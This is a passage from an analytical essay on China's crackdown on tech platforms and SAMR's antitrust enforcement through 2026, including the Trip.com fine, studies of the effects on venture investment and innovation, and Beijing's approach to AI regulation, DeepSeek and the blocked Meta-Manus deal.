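This explanation deals with a weakness in both Creemers's and Zhang's accounts, since problems that had lasted for years cannot by themselves explain a sudden response. However, the Party holds a congress every five years, and the one in 2017 brought no comparable campaign against the platforms. Zhang also dates the first easing to early 2022, before that year's congress. Leaders might want calm just before a congress, but they might equally want a visible campaign, and we can't tell which from the calendar alone.

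Naughton has also described the campaign in terms closer to Creemers's. In a Stanford talk that Batson (2021) reports in *Industrial policy, but for the whole society*, Naughton saw a new model taking hold, in which the government decisively steers an economy that remains mostly a market.

### Was the campaign foreseeable, and did anyone coordinate it?

Creemers thinks anyone who read policy documents could have seen the campaign coming. Drafting of the Personal Information Protection Law and the Data Security Law began in 2018, the year China passed its E-Commerce Law, and the State Council's list of tasks followed in 2019. The collapse of peer-to-peer lending had cost investors about 800 billion yuan and left financial regulators nervous about other online lenders. By contrast, Naughton (2021) calls the changes "abrupt and unanticipated" in *What's Behind China's Regulatory Storm*.

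The documents showed the direction of policy, but Creemers concedes that companies might not have anticipated its intensity. Other official texts pointed the opposite way. In 2019, the year of the State Council's list, the government's work report still promised "tolerant and cautious" regulation. Ant's high valuation just before its share sale collapsed does not suggest that investors expected a crackdown either. The early drafts are therefore evidence against the idea that Xi acted on a whim, but they do little to weaken Zhang's theory, which mainly tries to explain why the response was delayed and then so forceful.

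Creemers's view of coordination is closer to Zhang's than the phrase "planned rectification" suggests. After reading dozens of documents from Party and government bodies, he found no single cause and no clear evidence of much coordination between agencies. Financial rules developed nearly in parallel with rules on competition, consumer protection and worker protection.

An analyst at Trivium China, a research firm, went further in the DigiChina forum and called the campaign a collection of separate overhauls. Officials grouped them under the phrase "disorderly expansion of capital", which appeared only after the campaign had begun. Some had a clear purpose and produced clear rules. For example, banking regulators took charge of online lending and imposed capital requirements, and tutoring companies had to become non-profits. Other overhauls remained vague. The CAC fined Didi more than $1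 billion over data security but, citing national security, did not fully explain the decision. An Asia Society fellow in the same forum also distinguished the censorship campaigns of those years from technology regulation, since Chinese censorship has its own history.

The Trivium analyst's most interesting evidence concerns doubts inside the system. On 3 January 2023 a prominent professor, invited to lecture by the National People's Congress, China's legislature, told lawmakers that traditional ideas of monopoly were outdated and that stifling platforms would hold back the digital economy. The analyst concluded that Beijing was scarcely closer to agreement about big technology companies than in September 2020. One lecture can't prove that, but others in China had similar doubts. According to Pekingnology's *Presentation of PKU's half-year research on China's "platform economy"*, a Peking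 University team thought monopoly might not be a prominent problem among Chinese platforms and advised against campaign-style supervision.

Pei's account requires the most direction from above and has the least evidence of it. Zhang can explain how agencies act at the same time without a common plan, because each rushes to respond to the same signal from the leaders. This explanation fits what Creemers and the Trivium analyst found in the documents and is one of the better arguments for her model.

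### How good was SAMR's legal reasoning?

Legal scholar Liyang Hou counted 107 antitrust decisions by SAMR against digital platforms up to the end of 2024. Only four concerned abuse of dominance. One blocked a merger, and the other 102 penalised companies for mergers they had not reported.

Hou thinks SAMR relied formalistically on market share when it found Alibaba dominant, and paid too little attention to how the market was changing. Alibaba's market share by revenue fell from 86% in 2015 to 71% in 2019. Hou attributes the loss to Pinduoduo, a shopping platform that was founded in 2015 and had more active users than Alibaba by March 2021. Hou argues that if a newcomer could grow that fast, Alibaba lacked the power to keep competitors out. Hou makes a similar objection to the Meituan decision and adds that neither decision contains a quantitative analysis of how far exclusivity had shut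 rivals out.

The second objection is stronger than the first. Chinese law lets the regulator presume dominance when one company holds half of a market, and Alibaba still held well over half. Pinduoduo's growth does not show that exclusivity was harmless either, because Pinduoduo might have grown faster without it. An analysis of the effects would have tried to measure this, but Hou doubts that SAMR could gather enough market data for one in so short an investigation. Without such an analysis, other companies cannot tell whether exclusive contracts are illegal for every dominant platform or only when they do measurable harm.

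Hou also criticises two merger decisions about Tencent. Hou argues that SAMR should not have reviewed the merger of Huya and Douyu, since Tencent already controlled one of the game-streaming companies alone and the other jointly with another shareholder. This is debatable, as European rules treat a change from joint to sole control as a merger. The other decision concerned Tencent's purchase of China Music Group, completed in 2016 without being reported. The merged business held more than 80% of exclusively licensed music. Hou would have expected SAMR to break it up, but SAMR accepted promises about future licensing, with no time limit. Hou says this almost amounts to regulating the music industry. That resembles Zhang's complaint that SAMR used antitrust cases to control other matters, although here SAMR imposed less than the law allowed.

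Hou calls the enforcement "movement-style", meaning that it came in a campaign. Hou also thinks it deterred too little, citing the rise in the companies' share prices after the fines. This is weak evidence, because Alibaba's shares had fallen sharply when the investigation began, and the later rise probably reflected relief that the uncertainty was over.

Other lawyers viewed the campaign more favourably. Marco Colino (2022), in *The Incursion of Antitrust into China’s Platform Economy*, found the attack on the platforms "as effective as it has been baffling" and thought it had greatly advanced Chinese antitrust policy, though the stronger system also carried risks. She places it in a worldwide movement against large platforms and calls antitrust only one of several battlefields. One of her examples shows that SAMR was able and willing to punish abuse before the campaign, though not yet by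 the large platforms. In April 2020 it fined a group of pharmaceutical companies 325.5 million yuan for excessive prices and unfair terms in the market for an injectable calcium drug. Wang and Gao (2022), in *China’s Antimonopoly Law Enforcement in the Digital Economy*, call 2021 the first remarkable year of such enforcement and worry more about what comes next, such as how to make platforms share data without endangering data security.

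### Did the campaign end?

In early 2023 a senior banking official said that the rectification of large platforms' financial businesses was "basically complete". The DigiChina contributor from the Peterson Institute warned against reading too much into this, because SAMR and the CAC had made no similar announcement. The Trivium analyst, however, thought SAMR had signalled that it would enforce the rules more leniently. An analyst at Rhodium Group, another research firm, expected fewer surprise investigations and fewer record fines, but did not expect the platforms to regain their old freedom.

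Creemers saw no sign that any department meant to withdraw the new measures, and he expected SAMR's enlarged antitrust bureau to last. His essay also mentions competition rules with definitions like those for "gatekeepers" in the EU's Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on the largest platforms. Hou describes two such drafts from October 2021, which would have covered about 30 platforms. More than three years later SAMR had done nothing with them, and Hou suspected it had abandoned them. So the most ambitious part of the supposed new regime had not come into force. But the idea of grading platforms survived. MLex's *China policy adviser outlines platform-governance blueprint as SAMR sharpens competition focus* (2025) reports that an adviser at a think tank under the state planning agency was again calling for it.

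The events of 2026 allow a better test. If Chinese regulation is becoming harsh again, as Zhang would expect sooner or later, enforcement should increase suddenly after a signal from the leaders, several agencies should join in, and penalties should be heavier than they were for similar conduct before. If China has a lasting regime of the kind Creemers describes, cases should come more steadily, begin with complaints and apply known rules, with similar penalties for similar conduct.

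The leaders' signal was about "involution", the Chinese term for competition so fierce that it defeats itself. Caixin's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026) says the government had included the problem in its work report. In October 2025 authorities began a trial campaign in the hotel and restaurant industries, with a list of 49 practices that platforms should avoid. In one case, a platform's forced discounts left a restaurant with 1.25 yuan for a plate of dumplings that normally cost 18. On 23 March 2026 Beijing's city regulator and other departments summoned 12 platforms, including Meituan, JD.com and Ctrip, the main travel site of Trip.com Group.

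In April SAMR, the NDRC and the central cyberspace office jointly told platforms to stop malicious price wars, according to Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026). The NDRC, which had lost its antitrust role in 2018, was again involved in companies' prices. In June the Beijing regulator summoned five shopping platforms, some of which could not document the 10 billion yuan subsidies they had advertised. The clear signal and the series of summonses by several agencies look like the start of a swing. But the demands were milder than in 2021, and many concerned ordinary matters such as honest advertising.

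The Trip.com case is harder to classify. Xinhua's *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses* (2026) reports that SAMR received multiple complaints in 2025, opened an investigation in January 2026 and announced its decision on 25 July. The regulator found that Trip.com had abused a dominant position in online hotel booking. The company used its control over which hotels users saw, its platform rules and its technical tools to make certain hotels sign exclusive agreements and offer it the lowest price on the internet. A lowest-price clause can weaken competition between booking sites because a rival that charges hotels less commission cannot attract guests with cheaper rooms. SAMR fined Trip.com 3.521 billion yuan and confiscated 1.658 billion yuan of illegal gains, for a total of 5.179 billion. It also ordered the company to return 122 million yuan deducted from hotels' reserve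 funds.

The Alibaba and Meituan cases also punished exclusivity, so the Trip.com decision continues earlier enforcement. China Daily's *Trip.com hit with massive fine, penalty* (2026) cites experts who saw the decision as extending that enforcement from explicit exclusive contracts to algorithms and the allocation of traffic. An official adviser told Xinhua that the case showed a commitment to routine enforcement. The government prefers to describe its enforcement as routine, so the adviser's statement is weaker evidence of this than the fact that the case began with complaints.

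The penalty points more towards a swing. Chen (2026), in *China hits Trip.com with US$765 million antitrust penalty*, gives the group's revenue for 2025 as 62.4 billion yuan, so the fine alone came to about 5.6% of it:

3.521 billion yuan ÷ 62.4 billion yuan ≈ 5.6%

Alibaba paid 4% of its sales in China and Meituan paid 3%. Trip.com's revenue includes its foreign business, so its rate would be even higher as a share of sales in China alone. SAMR may have had good reasons for the difference, such as how long the abuse lasted.

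The length of Trip.com's abuse is a problem for Creemers. Global Times' *China’s top market regulator fines Trip.com 5.179b yuan for abusing its dominance* (2026) reports that SAMR found the abuse had gone on since 2020. Trip.com was therefore pressing hotels into exclusive deals while SAMR was fining Alibaba and Meituan for the same kind of conduct, and continued to do so for years afterwards. Under a permanent regime with effective supervision, regulators should have noticed sooner. The delay fits Zhang's account of regulators who hold back after a painful campaign, and it supports Hou's argument about weak deterrence better than the share prices do. But Trip.com may also have hidden its methods well, since pressure applied through an algorithm is harder to detect than pressure written into a contract.

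In September Beijing's market regulator opened investigations into units of Meituan and Alibaba and into the travel companies Tongcheng and Tujia. Despite its headline, The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026) describes suspected breaches of unfair competition law. Regulators used the same kind of milder statute against Alibaba before 2020. Four investigations in one industry within two months of the Trip.com decision suggest a campaign, though the choice of law suggests a fairly moderate one. The investigations could also be ordinary follow-up, if SAMR had learned from the Trip.com case that the same practices were common among the company's competitors.

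SAMR set out its plans for 2026 to 2030 at a press conference on 2 December. China News Service reported that it promised new antitrust guidelines for platforms, routine monitoring of risky industries and rules to make penalties consistent in similar cases, all of which would suit a lasting regime. It also announced special enforcement campaigns and said it would publicise a batch of major cases as a deterrent. It said it would do more research on lowest-price demands, about four months after punishing Trip.com for them. A senior official added, according to the China Securities Journal, that SAMR would combine regulation with promoting development, so companies can find support in the statement for either expectation.

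The case totals are just as mixed. SAMR handled 369 cases of cartels, abuse and illegal mergers from 2021 to 2025, along with 290 cases of officials restricting competition, the Economic Information Daily reported. In 2021 alone it had counted 175 cases of all these kinds. If it used the same definitions throughout, the average for the following four years was:

(369 + 290 − 175) ÷ 4 = 121 cases a year

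Enforcement fell by about 30% from the campaign year but stayed slightly above the 108 or so cases of 2020. Creemers is right that SAMR did not return to its earlier inactivity. But so many of the cases concerned local governments that the total is weak evidence about large platforms, and Zhang's theory is about how regulators treat the companies that the leaders favour.

Naughton and Blanchette's calendar could also explain the events of 2026. The next Party congress is due in autumn 2027, so the Trip.com fine came about as long before a congress as the main actions of 2021 did. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if enforcement eases again in early 2027, before any obvious damage to the companies, the calendar would explain it better than Zhang's model.

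## What did the crackdown do to investment, innovation and AI?

Zhang's view of the crackdown became much harsher within about two years. In 2022 she wrote that it seemed to have restored some of the balance between innovation and regulation that China had lost during years of rapid growth. It had given merchants, drivers and couriers more bargaining power against the platforms, though she was unsure the gains would last, because the companies were still lobbying.

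By 2024, when *High Wire* came out, Zhang saw "few, if any, positive outcomes" from the crackdown, as she told The Strategist in *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*. It had not brought in new competitors, seemed to have entrenched the old ones, and had driven capital out of consumer technology. The state was expanding its role, for example through golden shares, while private firms retreated. Private and state-backed investors were turning to hard tech, such as chips, robotics and advanced manufacturing.

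The two verdicts partly concern different things, since a courier can have better terms while a start-up in the same industry struggles to raise money. Zhang told The Strategist that the authorities should have stepped in much earlier, when Alibaba and Tencent were buying up other companies, so she did not turn against antitrust. Beijing would hardly regard the move into hard tech as a failure, but researchers can check her claims about investors and new firms.

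### Fewer deals near the big platforms

The most direct evidence comes from *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, *Management Science*, 2025). The researchers tracked start-ups and venture capital in 168 Chinese industries from a year before SAMR issued the Platform Guidelines in February 2021 to a year after. They classed an industry as exposed if Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan or JD.com operated there or had invested in one of its listed companies or largest start-ups. This covered 41 industries, from payments and ride-hailing to comics and fitness apps. The other 127 were the comparison group.

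Using a method called difference-in-differences, the researchers took the change in the exposed industries after February 2021 and subtracted the change in the unexposed industries over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that affected all industries alike, such as the general state of the economy. The result measures the effect of the guidelines only if the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel, as they had in the months before.

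In their summary, *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, the researchers report that monthly investments in the exposed industries fell by 22.66% and the entry of new firms by 17.37%, relative to the comparison group. Most of the fall in investment was in early-stage funding. Investors did not appear to have simply moved their money abroad. The start-ups that entered the exposed industries resembled the big platforms less than earlier entrants had.

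"Relative" matters here, because 2021 was a record year for Chinese venture capital. An earlier version of the study, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, gives the averages behind the estimate. Investments per exposed industry went from 3.43 a month to 3.08, a change too small to be statistically significant. In the unexposed industries they rose from 3.84 to 5.18. So the exposed industries mostly missed out on a boom. Multiplying by the number of industries gives the totals:

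Before: 41 × 3.43 + 127 × 3.84 ≈ 628 investments a month

After: 41 × 3.08 + 127 × 5.18 ≈ 784 investments a month

Overall activity rose by about a quarter. These figures count each investor in each deal once, regardless of how much they invested, so they are not directly comparable with the record total in money, but both rose.

If investors who avoided the exposed industries put their money into the unexposed ones instead, difference-in-differences overstates the damage. The following figures are invented to show how.

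| Invented figures, billion yuan a year | Before | After, without the guidelines | After, with the guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed industries | 100 | 125 | 100 |
| Unexposed industries | 100 | 125 | 150 |
| Total | 200 | 250 | 250 |

In this example, the guidelines lead investors to move 25 billion yuan from exposed to unexposed industries. The exposed industries get 100 billion instead of 125 billion, a loss of 20%. But a researcher cannot observe what would have happened without the guidelines. Because the unexposed industries grew by 50%, the researcher assumes that the exposed ones would have grown to 150 billion, and reports a fall of one third. Total investment reaches a record, as it would have without the guidelines, and the amount is the same.

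Zhang describes a shift of this kind, into hard tech. The study offers little evidence that investors moved there. Its main sample leaves out 16 industries that the government favoured under its "Made in China 2025" plan for advanced manufacturing. If investors had rushed into those industries in particular, adding them to the sample should have widened the gap. In the working paper it narrowed slightly, from 23.5% to 21.2%. (The paper gives the main estimate as 26.73%, which is a logarithmic coefficient read directly as a percentage. The exact conversion is 1 − e^(−0.2673) ≈ 23.5%, close to the published figure.) But the number of deals is a poor measure of investment in hard tech, where a single chip plant can cost more than hundreds of apps.

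The figures for new firms look worse. Entry fell from 5.91 firms a month to 2.90 in the average exposed industry, but it also fell elsewhere, from 5.84 to 3.93. Either something was reducing entry across the economy, or young companies were slow to appear in the databases. Only the extra decline in exposed industries can be attributed to the crackdown.

### Was it the antitrust rules?

Several other policies affected the same industries in the same year. After opening the Didi review in July 2021, the CAC introduced strict data rules and security reviews for data-rich companies that wanted to list abroad. Foreign listings were an important way for venture investors to get their money back. The government also cracked down that July on private tutoring, in which the big platforms had invested heavily.

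Rong and colleagues accounted for the tutoring rules by dropping six education industries, which barely changed the result. They could not do the same for the data and listing rules, because those affected much of the exposed group. They also repeated the analysis 500 times with 41 randomly chosen industries as the exposed group, and the average effect was close to zero. This makes it unlikely that their result was due to chance, but another policy aimed at the same companies could still explain it.

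The timing offers more support for an effect from the guidelines. The gap in investment opened in February, five months before the Didi review, and the estimate grew to about 28% when the researchers looked only at the six months on either side of the guidelines. But the widest gap in those first six months came in July, the month of that review. The February fall could also have been a delayed reaction to the halt of Ant's share sale or to the Alibaba investigation, since venture deals take time to negotiate. The study is therefore better evidence about the crackdown as a whole than about SAMR's guidelines.

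The estimate also leaves out investments by the six companies themselves, which had been large backers of start-ups. Tencent cut its stake in JD.com from 17% to 2.3% in December 2021, and ByteDance disbanded its strategic investment department the next month. Start-ups near the platforms probably lost more funding than the estimate shows. Some of that loss was intended, because one purpose of the guidelines was to restrain the platforms' acquisitions.

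This evidence supports Zhang's claim about investor confidence fairly well. The claim that incumbents became entrenched has weaker support. Fewer new firms would protect the large platforms as a group, but Alibaba was losing ground to Pinduoduo throughout. The effect on innovation is also unclear, because a count of start-ups can't establish whether the missing ones would have invented anything.

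### Share prices and Alibaba's research budget

In *Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value*, Huang, Yin and colleagues (2025) used daily share prices from 2010 to 2022 for an event study of internet platforms listed in Hong Kong and the United States. This method estimates how a share price would normally have moved around an announcement and treats any difference from the actual movement as the market's reaction.

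When China opened an antitrust investigation, the target's value fell significantly and its competitors' value rose. When the investigation ended, the target recovered, while other leading platforms that engaged in the same kind of exclusive dealing lost value. European and American antitrust actions had only minor effects on American platforms. The researchers attribute the difference to the duration and uncertainty of enforcement, and to investors' belief that the Chinese authority has more discretion.

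The recovery fits Zhang's idea of fragility, since investors seem to have feared the unknown outcome more than the actual penalty. The gains for competitors are harder to reconcile with her pessimistic conclusion. Shareholders evidently expected an investigation of one platform to help the others, which is what antitrust enforcement is supposed to do. But those competitors were already large enough to be listed, so a rise in JD.com's share price is compatible with a shortage of new companies.

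A separate 2025 case study of Alibaba found that its profit margins and its spending on research and development both declined significantly after the fine. The study argued that a company with smaller monopoly profits has less incentive to innovate, though it also reported signs of tacit collusion among the platforms and described the enforcement as justified. The fall in margins is weak evidence of harm, because lower margins would be the intended result if exclusivity had let Alibaba overcharge merchants. The fall in research spending is more worrying, but a study of one company cannot separate the effect of the fine from the effects of the lockdowns, weak consumer spending and competition from Pinduoduo. Alibaba's rivals may also have spent more on research once merchants could leave Alibaba.

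### Lenient rules for AI, for now

In *High Wire*, Zhang argues that Chinese regulators are regulating AI lightly to give domestic companies an advantage over American and European ones. She told The Strategist that this light regulation "could sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow".

Chinese AI had an earlier permissive period, from 2017 to early 2020, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the "Go-Go Era". It combined state planning, heavy investment and minimal regulation, and in 2017 China attracted 48% of the world's equity investment in AI. The period ended before the campaign against the platforms began, so AI policy did not simply follow the cycle of platform regulation.

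Yeo doubts two of Zhang's reasons for expecting leniency. The first is that the CAC has fewer staff and resources than older ministries. Yeo finds this paradoxical, because earlier chapters describe the CAC as a politically powerful "supra-regulator" with close ties to the Party. Zhang could answer that an agency powerful enough to remove Didi from the app stores may still have too few engineers to evaluate an AI model. Such an agency might well regulate too little for years and then too much, which would fit her theory, but she would have to give up the idea that the CAC is simply weak.

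Zhang thinks Washington's caution about regulating AI will discourage Beijing from regulating aggressively, since Beijing does not want to lose ground. Yeo doubts this too, noting that Xi said in 2014 that there is no national security without cybersecurity, and that the CAC already controls content strictly and intervenes in companies through golden shares. The quotation is weak evidence, because Xi said it at the start of the years in which China left its platforms largely alone. The point about content is stronger because it shows that "lenient" is too broad a word. A regulator can censor what a chatbot writes and still impose few limits on how fast its developer grows. Yeo leaves open whether generative AI will repeat the platforms' history and asks what conditions would cause a change.

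### The state as a platform company

Zhang's more recent work portrays the state more favorably. In *China scaling AI like platform company*, Yang and Zhang (2026) argue that the Chinese government behaves more like Apple or Nvidia than a central planner. S. Alex Yang, Zhang's co-author and husband, studies platforms and supply chains at London Business School. A platform company sets the rules, brings participants together and gains when the whole system grows, but it need not own the shops or cars that use its service. Their "platform state" likewise leaves most ownership to private entrepreneurs, who compete fiercely under its rules.

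The idea is meant to explain why Chinese industries can dominate the world while their companies struggle to make money. China controls more than 80% of the solar-panel supply chain, yet many of its solar firms are in financial trouble. On this account, the state accepts this because the return it wants is cheaper technology and stronger supply chains. Yang and Zhang expect the same in AI, where Chinese developers give away open models and earn little. They concede that the approach also produces misguided investment, chronic overcapacity and waste.

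In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, Zhang divides the state's work into three tasks, "grow, govern, and guard". To grow a market, officials find the first customers. Some cities organised test drives when electric cars were new, and Shenzhen has put humanoid robots on the street to direct traffic. Governing means settling conflicts and setting common standards. More than 120 companies, universities and industry groups have worked on standards for humanoid robots. Guarding means keeping data, talent, technology and capital from leaking to rivals. For example, China's limits on exporting car data have delayed Tesla's driver-assistance system there.

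DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open AI models, shows how small the state's financial share can be. According to Zhang, the National AI Fund bought less than 0.3% of DeepSeek in the company's first outside funding round. The fund received voting rights, but the other investors, including Tencent, did not. Zhang interprets the stake as a way to learn what DeepSeek is doing and to nudge it towards Chinese chips.

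That interpretation bears on her older claim, in *High Wire*, that China's leaders are badly informed. According to the notes to Sinica's *The Platform State*, a 2026 podcast with Yang and Zhang, nurturing private firms "solves the information deficit" of command and control. This is compatible with *High Wire* because the two claims can concern different kinds of information. Competition among private firms reveals things a planner doesn't know, such as which battery design will be cheapest. It doesn't reveal that lenders are defrauding savers or that an AI product is dangerous, and companies have good reason to hide such things. The platform state can therefore solve the planner's information problem while regulators remain badly informed.

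Two other changes are harder to reconcile. In *High Wire*, a rigid hierarchy slows bad news. In the interview with The Innovator, a "tightly coupled, hierarchical bureaucracy" is a strength that helped China consolidate regulatory power quickly. The Sinica notes also describe overshooting as a strategy for nudging industries, whereas the earlier theory treats it as an accident caused by late information and anxious officials. Perhaps Beijing overshoots on purpose when it promotes an industry and by accident when it disciplines one. Yang and Zhang would need evidence for that, such as documents showing that officials planned for too many entrants and a later shake-out. More than 400 electric vehicle makers have left the market since 2018, which fits such a plan and local governments all subsidising the same industry equally well.

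The DeepSeek stake could shorten the delay in Zhang's older model if the fund passed on what it learned about risks. But the fund has little incentive to do so, because its job is to build up Chinese AI and chips. In this it resembles the promotional ministries Zhang described in her first book, which protected companies.

The analogy with a platform company also has limits. Merchants can leave Alibaba for a competitor, but Zhang mentions reports that the government withholds the passports of top AI researchers. The host of Sinica asked whether this was just the East Asian developmental state "in new clothes", meaning the older model in which governments such as South Korea's steered private industry. China's steering does resemble that model, though its emphasis on rules and standards is somewhat new.

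In *China's Approach to AI*, Haiqing Yu (2026) gives a similar account without the corporate analogy. Yu starts from the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Yu calls building the stage "infrastructural statecraft" and the show "managed pluralism". The stage's layers include energy, computing power, chips and trained people. Under a programme that began in 2022, China has built data-centre clusters in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheaper. Public procurement guarantees domestic chipmakers a minimum level of demand while they catch up with Nvidia.

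Yu's account is better suited to explaining overcapacity because it includes the competition among provincial and city governments to attract talent and invest in favoured industries. Yang and Zhang compare the state to one company running one platform, which makes it sound more coordinated than it is. This is odd given how much of Zhang's earlier work was about rivalry between agencies. Yu also notes that other scholars have described Chinese AI regulation as "iterative" or "adaptive". If they are right, frequent small corrections could keep problems from building up to the kind of crisis Zhang expects.

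### Faster chip mergers and the Manus ban

SAMR has begun to take on some of the promotional role. Yicai's *市场监管总局部署开展经营者集中反垄断监管效能提升专项行动* (2026) reported in June that the agency would explore a fast track for merger reviews in particular industries. On 2 December, Xinhua reported that SAMR planned to set up this "green channel" to encourage innovation in chips, embodied AI (AI that controls machines such as robots), biomanufacturing, new kinds of batteries and commercial space.

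Most mergers already pass quickly. Ma (2026), in *市场监管总局：经营者集中简易案件平均审查时间从39.9天缩至18.6天*, reports that simple cases took an average of 18.6 days in 2026, down from 39.9 in 2014, and made up 88.8% of unconditional approvals. By 10 October 2026, SAMR had completed 440 reviews for the year, imposing conditions on three deals and prohibiting one. A fast track would therefore save the most time in complicated cases, which are also the most likely to harm competition.

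SAMR could assign more staff to these industries and review mergers faster without lowering its standard. But the plan recalls the years when Alibaba and Tencent bought companies without review. If SAMR now approves mergers of chip or robot makers with little scrutiny, it may face entrenched companies in those industries in ten years.

Beijing has been much less accommodating when an AI company tries to leave. Manus, which has Chinese roots but was based in Singapore, makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding an app or preparing a budget. Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to buy the company for about $2 billion, but China prohibited the purchase on 27 April 2026. The NDRC, not SAMR, made the decision. Its office for security review of foreign investment issued a one-line statement that did not name Meta, according to ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI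 startup Manus*. Zhou, a lawyer, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under review rules that took effect in 2021. In August Manus said it would return to operating independently, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026).

The case is poor evidence about antitrust because the NDRC acted rather than SAMR. In the Nvidia and Qualcomm cases, SAMR had to allege a breach of merger law, whatever the strategic motive. The NDRC could act on security grounds without arguing that the deal would harm competition. The ban fits the "guard" part of Zhang's thesis well. She says the authorities worry most about "Singapore washing", in which Chinese companies move abroad and sell directly to Western customers.

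The Manus decision is not yet the swing that Zhang predicts in *High Wire*, because Beijing was strict about foreign ownership but still lenient about AI products at home. That distinction may matter less to founders and investors, though. ABC News called the ban unexpected, and Zhang says new Chinese start-ups no longer consider an American listing. Selling to an American company now looks risky too. Rong and colleagues found that early-stage funding suffered most in 2021, so if the Manus decision has a similar effect, it should appear first in early funding for Chinese AI start-ups that hope to expand abroad.
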